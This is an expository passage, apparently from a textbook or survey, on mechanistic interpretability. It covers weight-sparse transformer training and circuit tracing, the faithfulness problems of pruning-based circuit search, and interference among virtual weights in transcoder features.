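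Natural sparsity thus mostly reduces the number of neurons that matter for a given question, but doesn't generally make each one readable. The token detectors in OPT are a small exception. Even the short lists of neurons leave many connections to explain. When Arora and colleagues also limited the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections, or 100 per neuron, to keep just over 80% of the preference for the right verb.

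## Training a network with few weights and reading its circuits

The neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B needed about 100 connections per neuron, partly because almost every weight in that model is nonzero. Gao and colleagues train weight-sparse transformers, which have few connections because most weights are forced to be exactly zero during training. These models are small, are trained on Python code, and take far more compute to train than ordinary ones, but a person can draw some of their circuits in full, down to single weights.

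### Why few connections should help

In a dense transformer with 2,048 channels in the residual stream, each MLP neuron has 2,048 incoming and 2,048 outgoing weights. To understand what the neuron does, a reader has to consider 4,096 numbers, few of which matter much individually. Gao and colleagues aimed to train networks with many more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. A reader can list that many connections in full, and the list is the same for every input.

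Sparse weights should also make it harder to spread a concept over many units. Suppose one neuron detects an open string and five later neurons use this information. If the first neuron writes to a single channel, this takes one weight for writing and five for reading. If it spreads the information over ten channels, this takes 10 weights for writing and 50 for reading. A dense model has all of these weights anyway, but a sparse model has to take the extra 54 away from other computations.

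Superposition likewise requires extra weights. In the example with three features 120 degrees apart, one of the two channels responds to all three features and the other to two. Writing the features therefore takes five nonzero weights, and reading them takes another five. With one channel per feature, writing and reading take three each. Because $L_0$ counts nonzero weights and not channels, Gao and colleagues can make the model wider without raising its $L_0$.

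Bricken and colleagues found a problem with sparse activations. A model with a single on-off neuron predicted better if the neuron had two meanings. Their argument depends on neurons being scarce, but in a wide weight-sparse model, neurons are plentiful and connections are scarce. Giving a neuron a second meaning that needs its own connections therefore helps much less.

Training with few weights still doesn't guarantee that each node has only one meaning. Gao and colleagues report that, especially in complex tasks, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also represent other concepts, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition within small groups of nodes may have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks. Another possible explanation is that their models are too narrow, since they have thousands of channels while a large sparse autoencoder has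 millions of latents.

### The training procedure

Most of the experiments use an 8-layer transformer with 2,048 channels, similar to GPT-2. The training data is Python code written by larger language models. It consists of 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more typical code, though some of the smaller models were trained only on the simple code.

At each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, updates every weight, including those that are currently zero. The procedure then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, so every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero entries.

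Suppose a matrix has four weights, (0.9, −0.5, 0, 0), and may keep only the two largest in magnitude. If an update produces (0.88, −0.3, 0.35, 0.05), the matrix becomes (0.88, 0, 0.35, 0). The third connection has replaced the second, so training can change which connections exist. However, a weight that is set to zero starts from zero again at the next step. To become nonzero, it has to exceed one of the kept weights in magnitude after a single update, which is difficult if they are all large.

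This may be one reason training works better when it starts with a dense network. Gao and colleagues lower the $L_0$ limit steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for their largest and sparsest models. They also raise the learning rate in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L_0}$, because sparser models need larger updates. In the sparsest models, where about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, this factor is about 32 times its value for a dense model. Without this adjustment, starting with a dense network didn't help.

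The procedure also keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel, so that no neuron loses all its connections. This reduces the number of dead neurons, but many still die, and the model's predictions become slightly worse.

The limit on $L_0$ also covers biases and token embeddings, and AbsTopK makes the activations mildly sparse. The model keeps one dense part, a table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Each entry is easy to interpret because it concerns only one pair of tokens, and the sparse weights don't need to store common pairs because the table does.

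A more familiar approach is to add an $L_0$ penalty to the loss, as JumpReLU autoencoders do for activations. Louizos and others did this for weights in 2018, using a smooth estimate of $L_0$ that has a usable gradient. Gao and colleagues tried a modified version on a toy language task, where it gave a slightly higher loss than their own method at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often drove all the weights to zero and stopped learning, so they had to set a minimum below which the penalty no longer applied. Keeping the largest entries avoids this problem because it fixes the number of nonzero weights directly, much as TopK fixes the number of active latents.

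The advantage of weight-sparse training seems to depend on limiting the number of nonzero weights while the network learns, not just on ending with many zeros. Training a dense network and then deleting its smallest weights takes less compute, but the network has already learned to compute with dense weights, and deleting some of them doesn't necessarily reorganise the computation. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned image classifiers this way and found that the circuits behind their decisions contained no fewer nodes than those of the dense original.

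### Why it costs so much

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar capability, both to train and to run. Current hardware can't take much advantage of zeros in arbitrary positions, even when they make up 99.9% of the weights.

Graphics processors have special units that multiply matrices in dense blocks. On an Nvidia H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. A program can multiply the zeros in a sparse weight matrix on the fast units, or skip them and use units that are about 16 times slower. Even in an ideal case, skipping zeros is faster only when fewer than about 1 in 16 weights are nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it was faster only when fewer than 1 in 100 were nonzero.

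Training also involves dense calculations that a sparse weight matrix doesn't remove. The gradient for each matrix is the product of two dense matrices, and AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, whether or not the weight is zero. Early in training, the procedure also has to compute with a dense or nearly dense network. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but think weight-sparse networks will never match the efficiency of dense ones. Even specialised hardware would need room for wires that can connect any input to any output.

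Weight sparsity also makes a model less capable. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero raises the model's loss on ordinary text while making its circuits smaller. A wider model with the same $L_0$ has both lower loss and smaller circuits, which suggests that larger models could be both capable and interpretable. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training for longer lowers the loss but generally makes the circuits larger.

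Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect to train frontier models this way. They hope to build a fully interpretable model with roughly the ability of GPT-3. They have also begun to link sparse models to existing dense ones through learned maps called bridges.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once. To find the relevant ones, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Another is to continue the code correctly depending on whether a variable was defined as a set or a string.

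For each task they look for the smallest set of nodes that still gives a low loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Each node $i$ has a mask $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays in the circuit and 0 otherwise. Its activation $x_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{x}_i = m_i x_i + (1 - m_i)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the node's average activation over the training text. This is mean ablation. A deleted node still contributes a constant, but it no longer carries information about the current input.

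The masks are the result of an optimisation that minimises

$$\text{task loss} + c \sum_i m_i,$$

where $c$ sets the price of a node. A mask can only switch between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient, and the method substitutes the gradient of a smooth function. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token position, so the circuit can't use one set of nodes for one sentence and another set for the next. Finally, the method adjusts the number of nodes to reach the target loss exactly and rescales the model's final scores. Gao and colleagues ran 256 of these searches for each combination of model and task to find good settings.

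They chose mean ablation over activation patching, a common alternative that replaces an activation with its value on a paired prompt. In one task, the paired prompts use the same variable name but give the variable different types. Patching leaves everything that depends on the name unchanged, so it would not detect the part of the circuit that copies the name. Mean ablation removes information about the name, which shows that the copying step matters.

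On average across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. The ratio was about the same at every target loss. As a check, Gao and colleagues deleted the circuit and kept the rest of the model, which then did much worse on the task.

Some of this reduction follows directly from setting most weights to zero. A dense circuit with 10 channels and 10 neurons that read from them has 100 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same 20 nodes might have only 15. Fewer edges help a reader, who has to explain each one, but the 16-fold figure doesn't show that fewer nodes take part in each task.

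### The string-closing circuit

Gao and colleagues drew the complete circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In this task, the model sees an opening parenthesis followed by a single or double quotation mark and must end the string with the same mark.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it indicates which kind of mark opened the string.

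An attention head in a later layer then carries this information to the end of the string. Attention heads let each token collect information from earlier ones. Every earlier token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and the current token has a query $q$. With one channel for the keys and one for the values, the head outputs

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{q k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{q k_j}},$$

an average of the values that gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In this circuit, the key comes from the neuron that detects a quotation mark, and the value comes from the neuron that records its type.

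Suppose the query is 5, the key is 1 at the quotation mark and 0 at all other tokens, and the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere. With 20 tokens in the context, the quotation mark receives a weight of

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 19} \approx 0.89.$$

The head therefore outputs 0.89 for a double mark and −0.89 for a single one, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. With 200 tokens the output shrinks to about 0.43 in size but keeps its sign, so the circuit still gives the right answer.

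In the real model the query is nearly constant too. Fixing it at one value across all training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, about 18% of the 0.000147 increase from removing it.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit. Someone who started from one of these neurons without knowing about the task would have only a few dozen connections to follow, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that the circuit could be found that way. At least one node also keeps its meaning outside the task, since on ordinary code its activation is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere.

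The example is unusually favourable, however. Gao and colleagues hand-picked the circuits they studied because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, partly to remove unnecessary nodes that the search had left behind. They also say that many nodes are less clean than this one.

### Counting brackets

The bracket circuit has to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It does this with an average. Each opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head with almost constant queries and keys averages the detector over all tokens so far. If there are $b$ opening brackets among $n$ tokens, the result is proportional to

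$$\frac{b}{n}.$$

A second attention head compares this with a threshold and promotes the double closing bracket if the value is high enough.

In a 10-token context, a flat list with one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 would distinguish them. But a nested list in a 20-token context also gives 0.1, so it looks flat. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can make a flat list look nested. The string circuit doesn't have this weakness because it relies on a sign, which doesn't change when an average shrinks.

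Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit, then found them in the full model on prompts unlike those used to find the circuit. This makes the result stronger evidence for the explanation than a low task loss. Very long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability.

The simplified version of this circuit has only 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out components that largely duplicate others, and the circuit's main channels have many other connections. The table gives the number of edges between each circuit's components and the rest of the network.

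| Behaviour | Components | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets, simplified | 6 channels | 283 |
| Counting brackets, with omitted parts | 65 channels and neurons | 1,500 |

Leaving out duplicated components and strengthening the remaining ones can hide superposition, so Gao and colleagues checked whether the duplication was real. One third-layer attention output closely follows a second-layer output. Replacing the third-layer output with a multiple of the second-layer one raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, while removing it raised the loss by 0.004, so most but not all of its effect is redundant. Gao and colleagues think the bracket and variable-type circuits would both be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

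### What the pruning search can get wrong

In February 2026, Drori replicated the main results using models trained on simple English stories. Drori counted nodes instead of edges and used three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and ending a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. Weight-sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the weight-sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. So weight-sparse models use fewer nodes for at least some tasks, which edge counts alone couldn't establish.

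Many of these circuits also looked interpretable. But when Drori tested whether they described the original models, several did not.

In one test, he changed the first task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a rule no sensible model of English would learn. Pruning still found a circuit that followed the rule with over 95% accuracy. This circuit had about 30 nodes, which is more than the 10 or so needed for the real task but still very few. Pruning had created a new behaviour by deleting selected parts of the model. Earlier studies had found that similar masks can make even networks with random weights perform well on image tasks.

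Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An attention head that attended back to the name in the full model attended equally to all tokens in the pruned one. The pruned circuit still worked because the head's remaining value channels were active almost only on names. This circuit alone therefore doesn't show how the original head finds the name.

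The task with two names tested how the circuits generalise. In a sentence such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. Drori found the circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these, a circuit can succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Sentences with two names of the same gender distinguish these rules, because only the first rule gives the right pronoun.

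The full model was right 89% of the time when the two names in a sentence had different genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender, so it mostly followed the first rule. Drori then ran the pruning search 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. Those circuits implemented the wrong rule, even though they came from the same model and did well on the training sentences.

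Normalisation explains part of the problem. A transformer rescales its residual stream before each layer, so deleting many nodes makes the remaining ones count for more. Suppose 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, in a stream of length 20. Dividing by the length gives this direction a strength of 0.25. If only 5 of these nodes remain and the stream's length falls to 2, they add 0.5 and the strength is still 0.25, so the 5 nodes appear to contribute as much as all 50 did. Dividing by the original length of 20 would give a strength of only 0.025.

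When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to names of the same gender in the wider of two models but worse in the narrower one, so fixing the scale is not a complete solution.

Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with a constant average. Gao and colleagues argued that this was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because moving activations away from their usual values should harm performance much more often than help. This is reasonable for nodes chosen in advance. But the pruning search selects sets of nodes whose deletion leaves the loss low, so it can pick out the rare cases in which an unusual combination of activations helps. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces an irrelevant node's activation with its value on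 a random input.

However, Drori's results don't apply directly to their circuits. He set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful. Mean ablation would have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. He also says that his results show a fault in the pruning method and provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The bracket errors, for example, occurred in the full model, so they don't depend on how a pruned model behaves.

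One proposed remedy is to delete different random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once. This would also expose nodes whose effects cancel, as in the earlier example with five neurons. A stricter version lets an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. Without limits, the adversary could break a good circuit by exploiting noise in particular inputs, so one version requires it to delete the same subset for every input in a batch. Researchers who break weight matrices into simpler components already train with random and adversarial deletions like these.

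Zhang uses other safeguards. The circuits have to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, so the search gains nothing by correcting them. The normalisation step can't amplify the remaining nodes more than the full model would. Zhang also compares circuits only after trimming them so that they reproduce their models equally well. These safeguards matter for comparisons between networks. Without the limit on amplification, circuits from the dense and moderately pruned classifiers lost far more accuracy in reproducing their models than those from the most heavily pruned ones, so pruning appeared to produce smaller circuits.

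Gao and colleagues compared models at equal task loss without these safeguards, so the 16-fold difference could contain an error of this kind. Zhang's classifiers only became sparse after training, so they don't show how large the error would be. Drori suggests developing a more faithful pruning method and then measuring the difference again.

### Explaining single weights

Another way to test weight-sparse training is to remove one weight at a time. This requires no task or circuit search, and the effects of several deletions can't cancel each other out. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many weights have a short description of the inputs on which they matter.

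The method sets a weight to zero, runs the network on a large sample of text, and records how much the network's prediction changes at each token. A language model receives the places that account for 90% of the total change and writes short Python functions to describe what those places have in common. For example, a function might check whether the current token is "import" or "from". The method tries about 100 functions for each weight and keeps the best one.

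To score a function $f$, they compare four versions of the model. $CE_0$ is the prediction loss of the original model, and $CE_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere. $CE_f$ is the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ holds, and $CE_{\neg f}$ is the loss when it is present only where $f$ does not hold. With $\Delta = CE_\varnothing - CE_0$, they calculate

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{CE_f - CE_0}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\neg f} - CE_0}{\Delta}.$$

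A good description has high recovery and a low inverse, so the score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where $f$ holds gives 2.3401, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else gives 2.3408, the inverse is 0.2. The score is 0.8, above the required 0.75.

The function must also be true on no more than half of all tokens. Otherwise, a function that was always true would get a perfect score. A function that chose half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5 and fail.

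Choosing the best of 100 functions makes some weights look interpretable by luck. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore score the chosen function again on new text, and their strictest measure uses ten separate samples. A weight passes this robust test only if its average score is at least 0.75 and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. They applied the test to nonzero MLP weights in four models:

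| Model | Same text | New text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. The robust rates are the most reliable because they remove most of the effect of luck, and they show the largest relative gap between sparse and dense models.

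Drori's two models allow the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Gao and colleagues trained their model on Python code, while Pythia was trained on a broad mixture of text, so the data could explain some of the difference between them. Code contains many words and symbols that a simple Python function can recognise.

The percentages also don't account for the difference in the number of nonzero weights. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so the dense model has about 50 nonzero weights for each one in the sparse model. For every 100 nonzero weights in the sparse model, about 10 pass the robust test and 90 don't. The dense model has 5,000 nonzero weights in their place, of which about 75 pass and 4,925 don't. So the dense model contains more weights with a good description, but also over 50 times as many without one.

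Weights that have a larger effect on the loss are easier to explain. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose removal changes the loss by at least 0.0001 pass the robust test. The pass rates can differ by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, and stronger models do better. But the networks ranked in the same order with all four language models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

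Even a perfect score shows only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation. The descriptions are also limited to nearby tokens, so they can't easily refer to the subject of a sentence or to whether a span of text names a person. A weight that depends on such things would fail even if a person could explain it clearly.

How well a description of a weight scores can depend heavily on which tokens it may use. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing quotation mark too early. Whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string depends on what came before, so the best description based only on the current token scored −0.98. With access to the previous eight tokens, the best description scored 0.83.

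Reading weights can also reveal details that a neuron's activations don't show. In the model from Gao and colleagues, one neuron fires mainly on numbers, so a reader would probably call it a number detector. The descriptions of its nine nonzero incoming weights are more specific, with some for one-digit numbers and others for two or three digits. In Drori's sparse model, a neuron that fires on verbs such as "said" and "whispered" has 86 incoming weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 with the largest effects. Some of these raise the neuron's activation on verbs of speaking, while others lower it on verbs of thinking, such as "believed" and "understood". A list of passages on which the neuron fires would not show that the network suppresses it on similar words.

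## Why sparse features are still joined by dense connections

In a weight-sparse model, a reader can list a neuron's connections from its few nonzero weights. Ordinary language models have dense weights and mostly polysemantic neurons, so researchers want to read the connections between transcoder features instead. But even if every feature were correct and only a few were active on each token, almost every pair of features would have a nonzero weight between them, and some of the largest weights would serve no purpose.

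### Multiplying out the path

Suppose a transcoder feature $s$ in an early layer has activation $a_s$ and decoder column $d_s$. It adds the vector $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream. A feature $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder weights $e_t$. The stream is a sum, so the part of $t$'s pre-activation that comes from $s$ is

$$e_t \cdot (a_s d_s) = a_s\,(e_t \cdot d_s).$$

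The virtual weight from $s$ to $t$ is $V_{ts} = e_t \cdot d_s$. Like a stored weight, it is the same for every input. Elhage and colleagues defined virtual weights for whole layers, as the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights, however many layers lie between them. This product leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream, and attention, which adds paths between tokens.

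A virtual weight is zero only if $e_t$ and $d_s$ are perpendicular, and too many features share the stream for most pairs to be perpendicular. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has channels, so after 25 layers, 100 neurons write to the stream for every channel. If the matrix of virtual weights were the identity, it would connect each feature only to its own counterpart, but no choice of directions can achieve this when there are more features than channels, by the same rank argument that proved the amortisation gap.

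Many of the virtual weights are small but not zero, because two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.016 in a stream with 4,096 channels. If 50 unrelated features are active at strength 1, their contributions to a later feature have random signs and add up to about 0.11. With 10,000 active features, the total would be about 1.6, more than the signal from one feature that should be connected. Sparse activity keeps this noise low on each input, but it doesn't make any of the virtual weights zero.

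### Three features in two channels

The smallest example again has three feature directions 120 degrees apart. The intended circuit copies each feature to its own output, so it needs only the three weights of 1 on the diagonal of $W^\top W$. The other six virtual weights, all −1/2, exist only because the features share two channels. They cause no error when one feature is active at a time, but they halve the output for (1, 1, 0). Someone who saw only the matrix would conclude that each feature is meant to suppress the other two.

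Correcting one of these weights makes another worse, because all nine entries in the matrix depend on the same three directions in a plane. If feature 2 is rotated until it is perpendicular to feature 1, the weights between them become zero, but its overlap with feature 3 changes from −0.5 to −0.87.

A network may still do better with this arrangement than with a tidier one. Suppose each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the others and always at strength 1. The 120-degree arrangement makes a squared error of 1/2 when two features are present and 3 when all three are, so its average error is

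$$\tfrac32\,p^2(1-p) + 3p^3.$$

The alternative is to give two features a channel each and drop the third, which gives an average error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$, the overlapping arrangement has an error of 0.00015, compared with 0.01 for dropping a feature. At $p = 0.5$, the errors are 0.56 and 0.5, so dropping a feature is better.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to represent 20 features in 5 channels. When the features were usually active, the network represented only the five most important, in perpendicular directions. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. Sparse activity is therefore one reason that the connections between features are dense.

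Weights between two layers also interfere when both layers store overlapping features. Chris Olah called this weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023). The interference between two intended weights equals the overlap of their source features times the overlap of their target features. If both layers use the 120-degree arrangement, the weight from feature 1 to its copy and the weight from feature 2 to its copy interfere by (−1/2)(−1/2) = 1/4. This is positive, so the two weights reinforce each other.

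### Large weights with no purpose

The unwanted entries are called interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied how to distinguish them from the weights a network needs. They describe the work as very preliminary and ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

Interference in the weights can be defined in two ways. The first compares each observed weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one that training would produce if it could set every connection between features freely. The interference is the difference between the two. The second removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the loss. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

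In the three-feature example, both definitions identify the six entries of −1/2 as interference, but they can give different results in other cases. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.8, comparing the two weights gives −0.2 of interference, while the loss test counts the whole 0.8 as useful. Neither definition is practical for a large model, because 10 million features form 100 trillion pairs, and one would have to train or test a weight for each.

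Discarding small weights would take much less computation. This works in their simplest model, which copies 100 features through 20 channels, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 on the diagonal are intended, and the rest are interference. When they retrained the model from a different random seed, the intended weights were clearly positive again, but the interference weights had no relation to the earlier ones. Comparing seeds is harder in a real language model because many learned features don't recur from one seed to another.

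Size doesn't reliably distinguish intended weights from interference when the intended weights themselves vary in size. A second model had to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$ for 128 features through 16 channels, where $v$ is a constant offset. The matrix $A$ had 8 blocks along its diagonal, and about 10% of the entries in each block were nonzero, with random values between 0 and 1. About 205 of its 16,384 entries were therefore intended, and some were close to zero. An interference weight can easily be larger than these small intended weights, because its size depends on the overlaps between directions. For example, a threshold of 0.2 would delete an intended weight of 0.1 and keep an interference weight of 0.3.

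In the transformer that Bricken and colleagues had studied, the useful and useless output weights of the base64 feature overlapped in size. Olah and his co-authors designed this model to imitate that overlap, but they could not find a version that kept all the properties they wanted when fully trained. The model shows that size can fail to distinguish useful weights from useless ones, but not how often this happens in practice.

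Interference weights are also real connections. If an unusual input activates two features that never occurred together in training, the weight between them affects the result, as it does for (1, 1, 0). Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such weights contribute to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. They think interference may matter less for questions about a model's goals, but are not fully convinced.

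### Every virtual weight in a small transformer

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million parameters and 256 channels in its residual stream. They replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder that has 4,096 features, then multiplied out every path between the model's 5,120 inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), features and outputs.

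| Connection | Number of entries | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to output tokens | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to output tokens | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Inputs to output tokens, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
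| Inputs to inputs, setting where attention goes | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

These weights total about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. They add nothing to what the model can do, because they are all products of the same small matrices.

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight raises the score of a wrong answer every time "IN" appears. Both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly trained transcoder can't have caused it.

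Such a weight can survive training because it has little effect. The rest of the model keeps the probability of "utions" so low that raising its score barely changes the prediction. Turner and his co-authors measure this with effectiveness, an estimate of how much the output probabilities change when a weight is removed. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to output token $j$, it is

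$$\tfrac12\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j(1-p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to that token. A weight is effective only if its source is active at times when its target is neither nearly impossible nor nearly certain.

Effectiveness doesn't say whether the change is for the better. For that they use helpfulness, the average rise in loss when the weight is removed, which is the loss test from the toy model. If the source has an activation of 1, removing the weight changes the loss on a token by

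$$\ln\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-w})\big) + w \cdot [\,j \text{ is the correct token}\,],$$

where the bracket is 1 if $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. For a positive weight the logarithm is negative. "utions" is never correct after "IN", so the second term is always zero and removing the weight always lowers the loss.

Suppose one weight has a value of 2 and leads to a token that has a probability of 0.0001 and is never correct. Another has a value of 0.5 and leads to a token that has a probability of 0.3 and is correct 30% of the time. When their source is active, the large weight has an effectiveness of 0.0002 and a helpfulness of −0.00009, while the small weight has an effectiveness of 0.026 and a helpfulness of +0.024. The small weight has over 100 times the effect of the large one, and it improves the predictions.

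In the real model, the "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For example, the largest ones from a feature for Chinese text lead to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. For a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages, however, the largest weights lead to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these down the list but still leaves harmful weights among the helpful ones.

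Another feature shows that a weight can be misleading even when it isn't interference. The feature fires on line breaks in code, but its largest positive inputs come from token positions. The same position information also arrives through attention with the opposite sign, so the two contributions nearly cancel. Negative weights from other whitespace tokens have more effect. Attention activates the feature in code, and these weights keep it off on everything except line breaks.

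### How many weights are left

Turner and his co-authors then removed virtual weights across the whole model, starting with the least effective. They measured the loss in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The full model has a loss of 3.38 nats on new text, compared with 8.32 for giving every token equal probability.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
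| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the weights therefore increases the loss by about 0.01 nats, far less than removing the same number by size. But the remaining 99 million weights are still 34 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, made the predictions much worse.

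A better way of choosing weights might do more, so they measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights to estimate how many are worth keeping. Of these, 47.6% were helpful on average. This figure alone is weak evidence, because random noise would also make about half of the measurements positive. But the helpful weights contributed about 13 times as much in total as the harmful ones took away, and tens of percent of the sample were helpful beyond the margin of error.

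The top 2.43% of the virtual weights provide an estimated 90% of this help, and the top 13.6% provide 99%. Across the whole model, that is about 8 million and 45 million weights, so even the smaller set is nearly three times the original parameter count. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, but removing many at once could have a different effect.

Interference explains only part of the density. Turner and his co-authors suspect that the rest comes from the choice of units. Suppose 100 French words can each be followed by any of 100 others. Describing this word by word takes 10,000 weights, but putting a single unit for "French" in between reduces that to 200. Testing weights one at a time can't reveal the shorter description, because each of the 10,000 is helpful.

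The transcoder may also contribute to the dense connections. Some of its features are polysemantic, and a feature with two meanings needs useful connections for both. The transcoder's reconstruction error is added directly to the output as a correction that the virtual weights don't account for, so some of the pruned model's performance comes from a part nobody has explained. The transformer was also small, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. The numbers could be quite different in a model with many layers, where measuring helpfulness for every weight would take far too much compute.

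### Tracing one prompt at a time

A reader can avoid most interference weights by explaining the model's behavior on a single input. Suppose two layers each have 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on that input. The layers are joined by 100 million virtual weights, but at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 of them connect two active features. An attribution graph shows only the active features and the connections between them. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main reason for studying these graphs.

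The strength of each connection is the source feature's activation times the weight between the two features. Suppose a feature has incoming weights of 0.5, 3 and −0.2 from features A, B and C, whose activations are 4, 0 and 5. The connections then have strengths of 2, 0 and −1, which add up to a pre-activation of 1. The largest weight, 3, contributes nothing on this input because B is inactive.

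Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025) built such graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their actual values and added the transcoder's errors back as constants. The resulting model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly, and each feature's pre-activation is the sum of its incoming connections.

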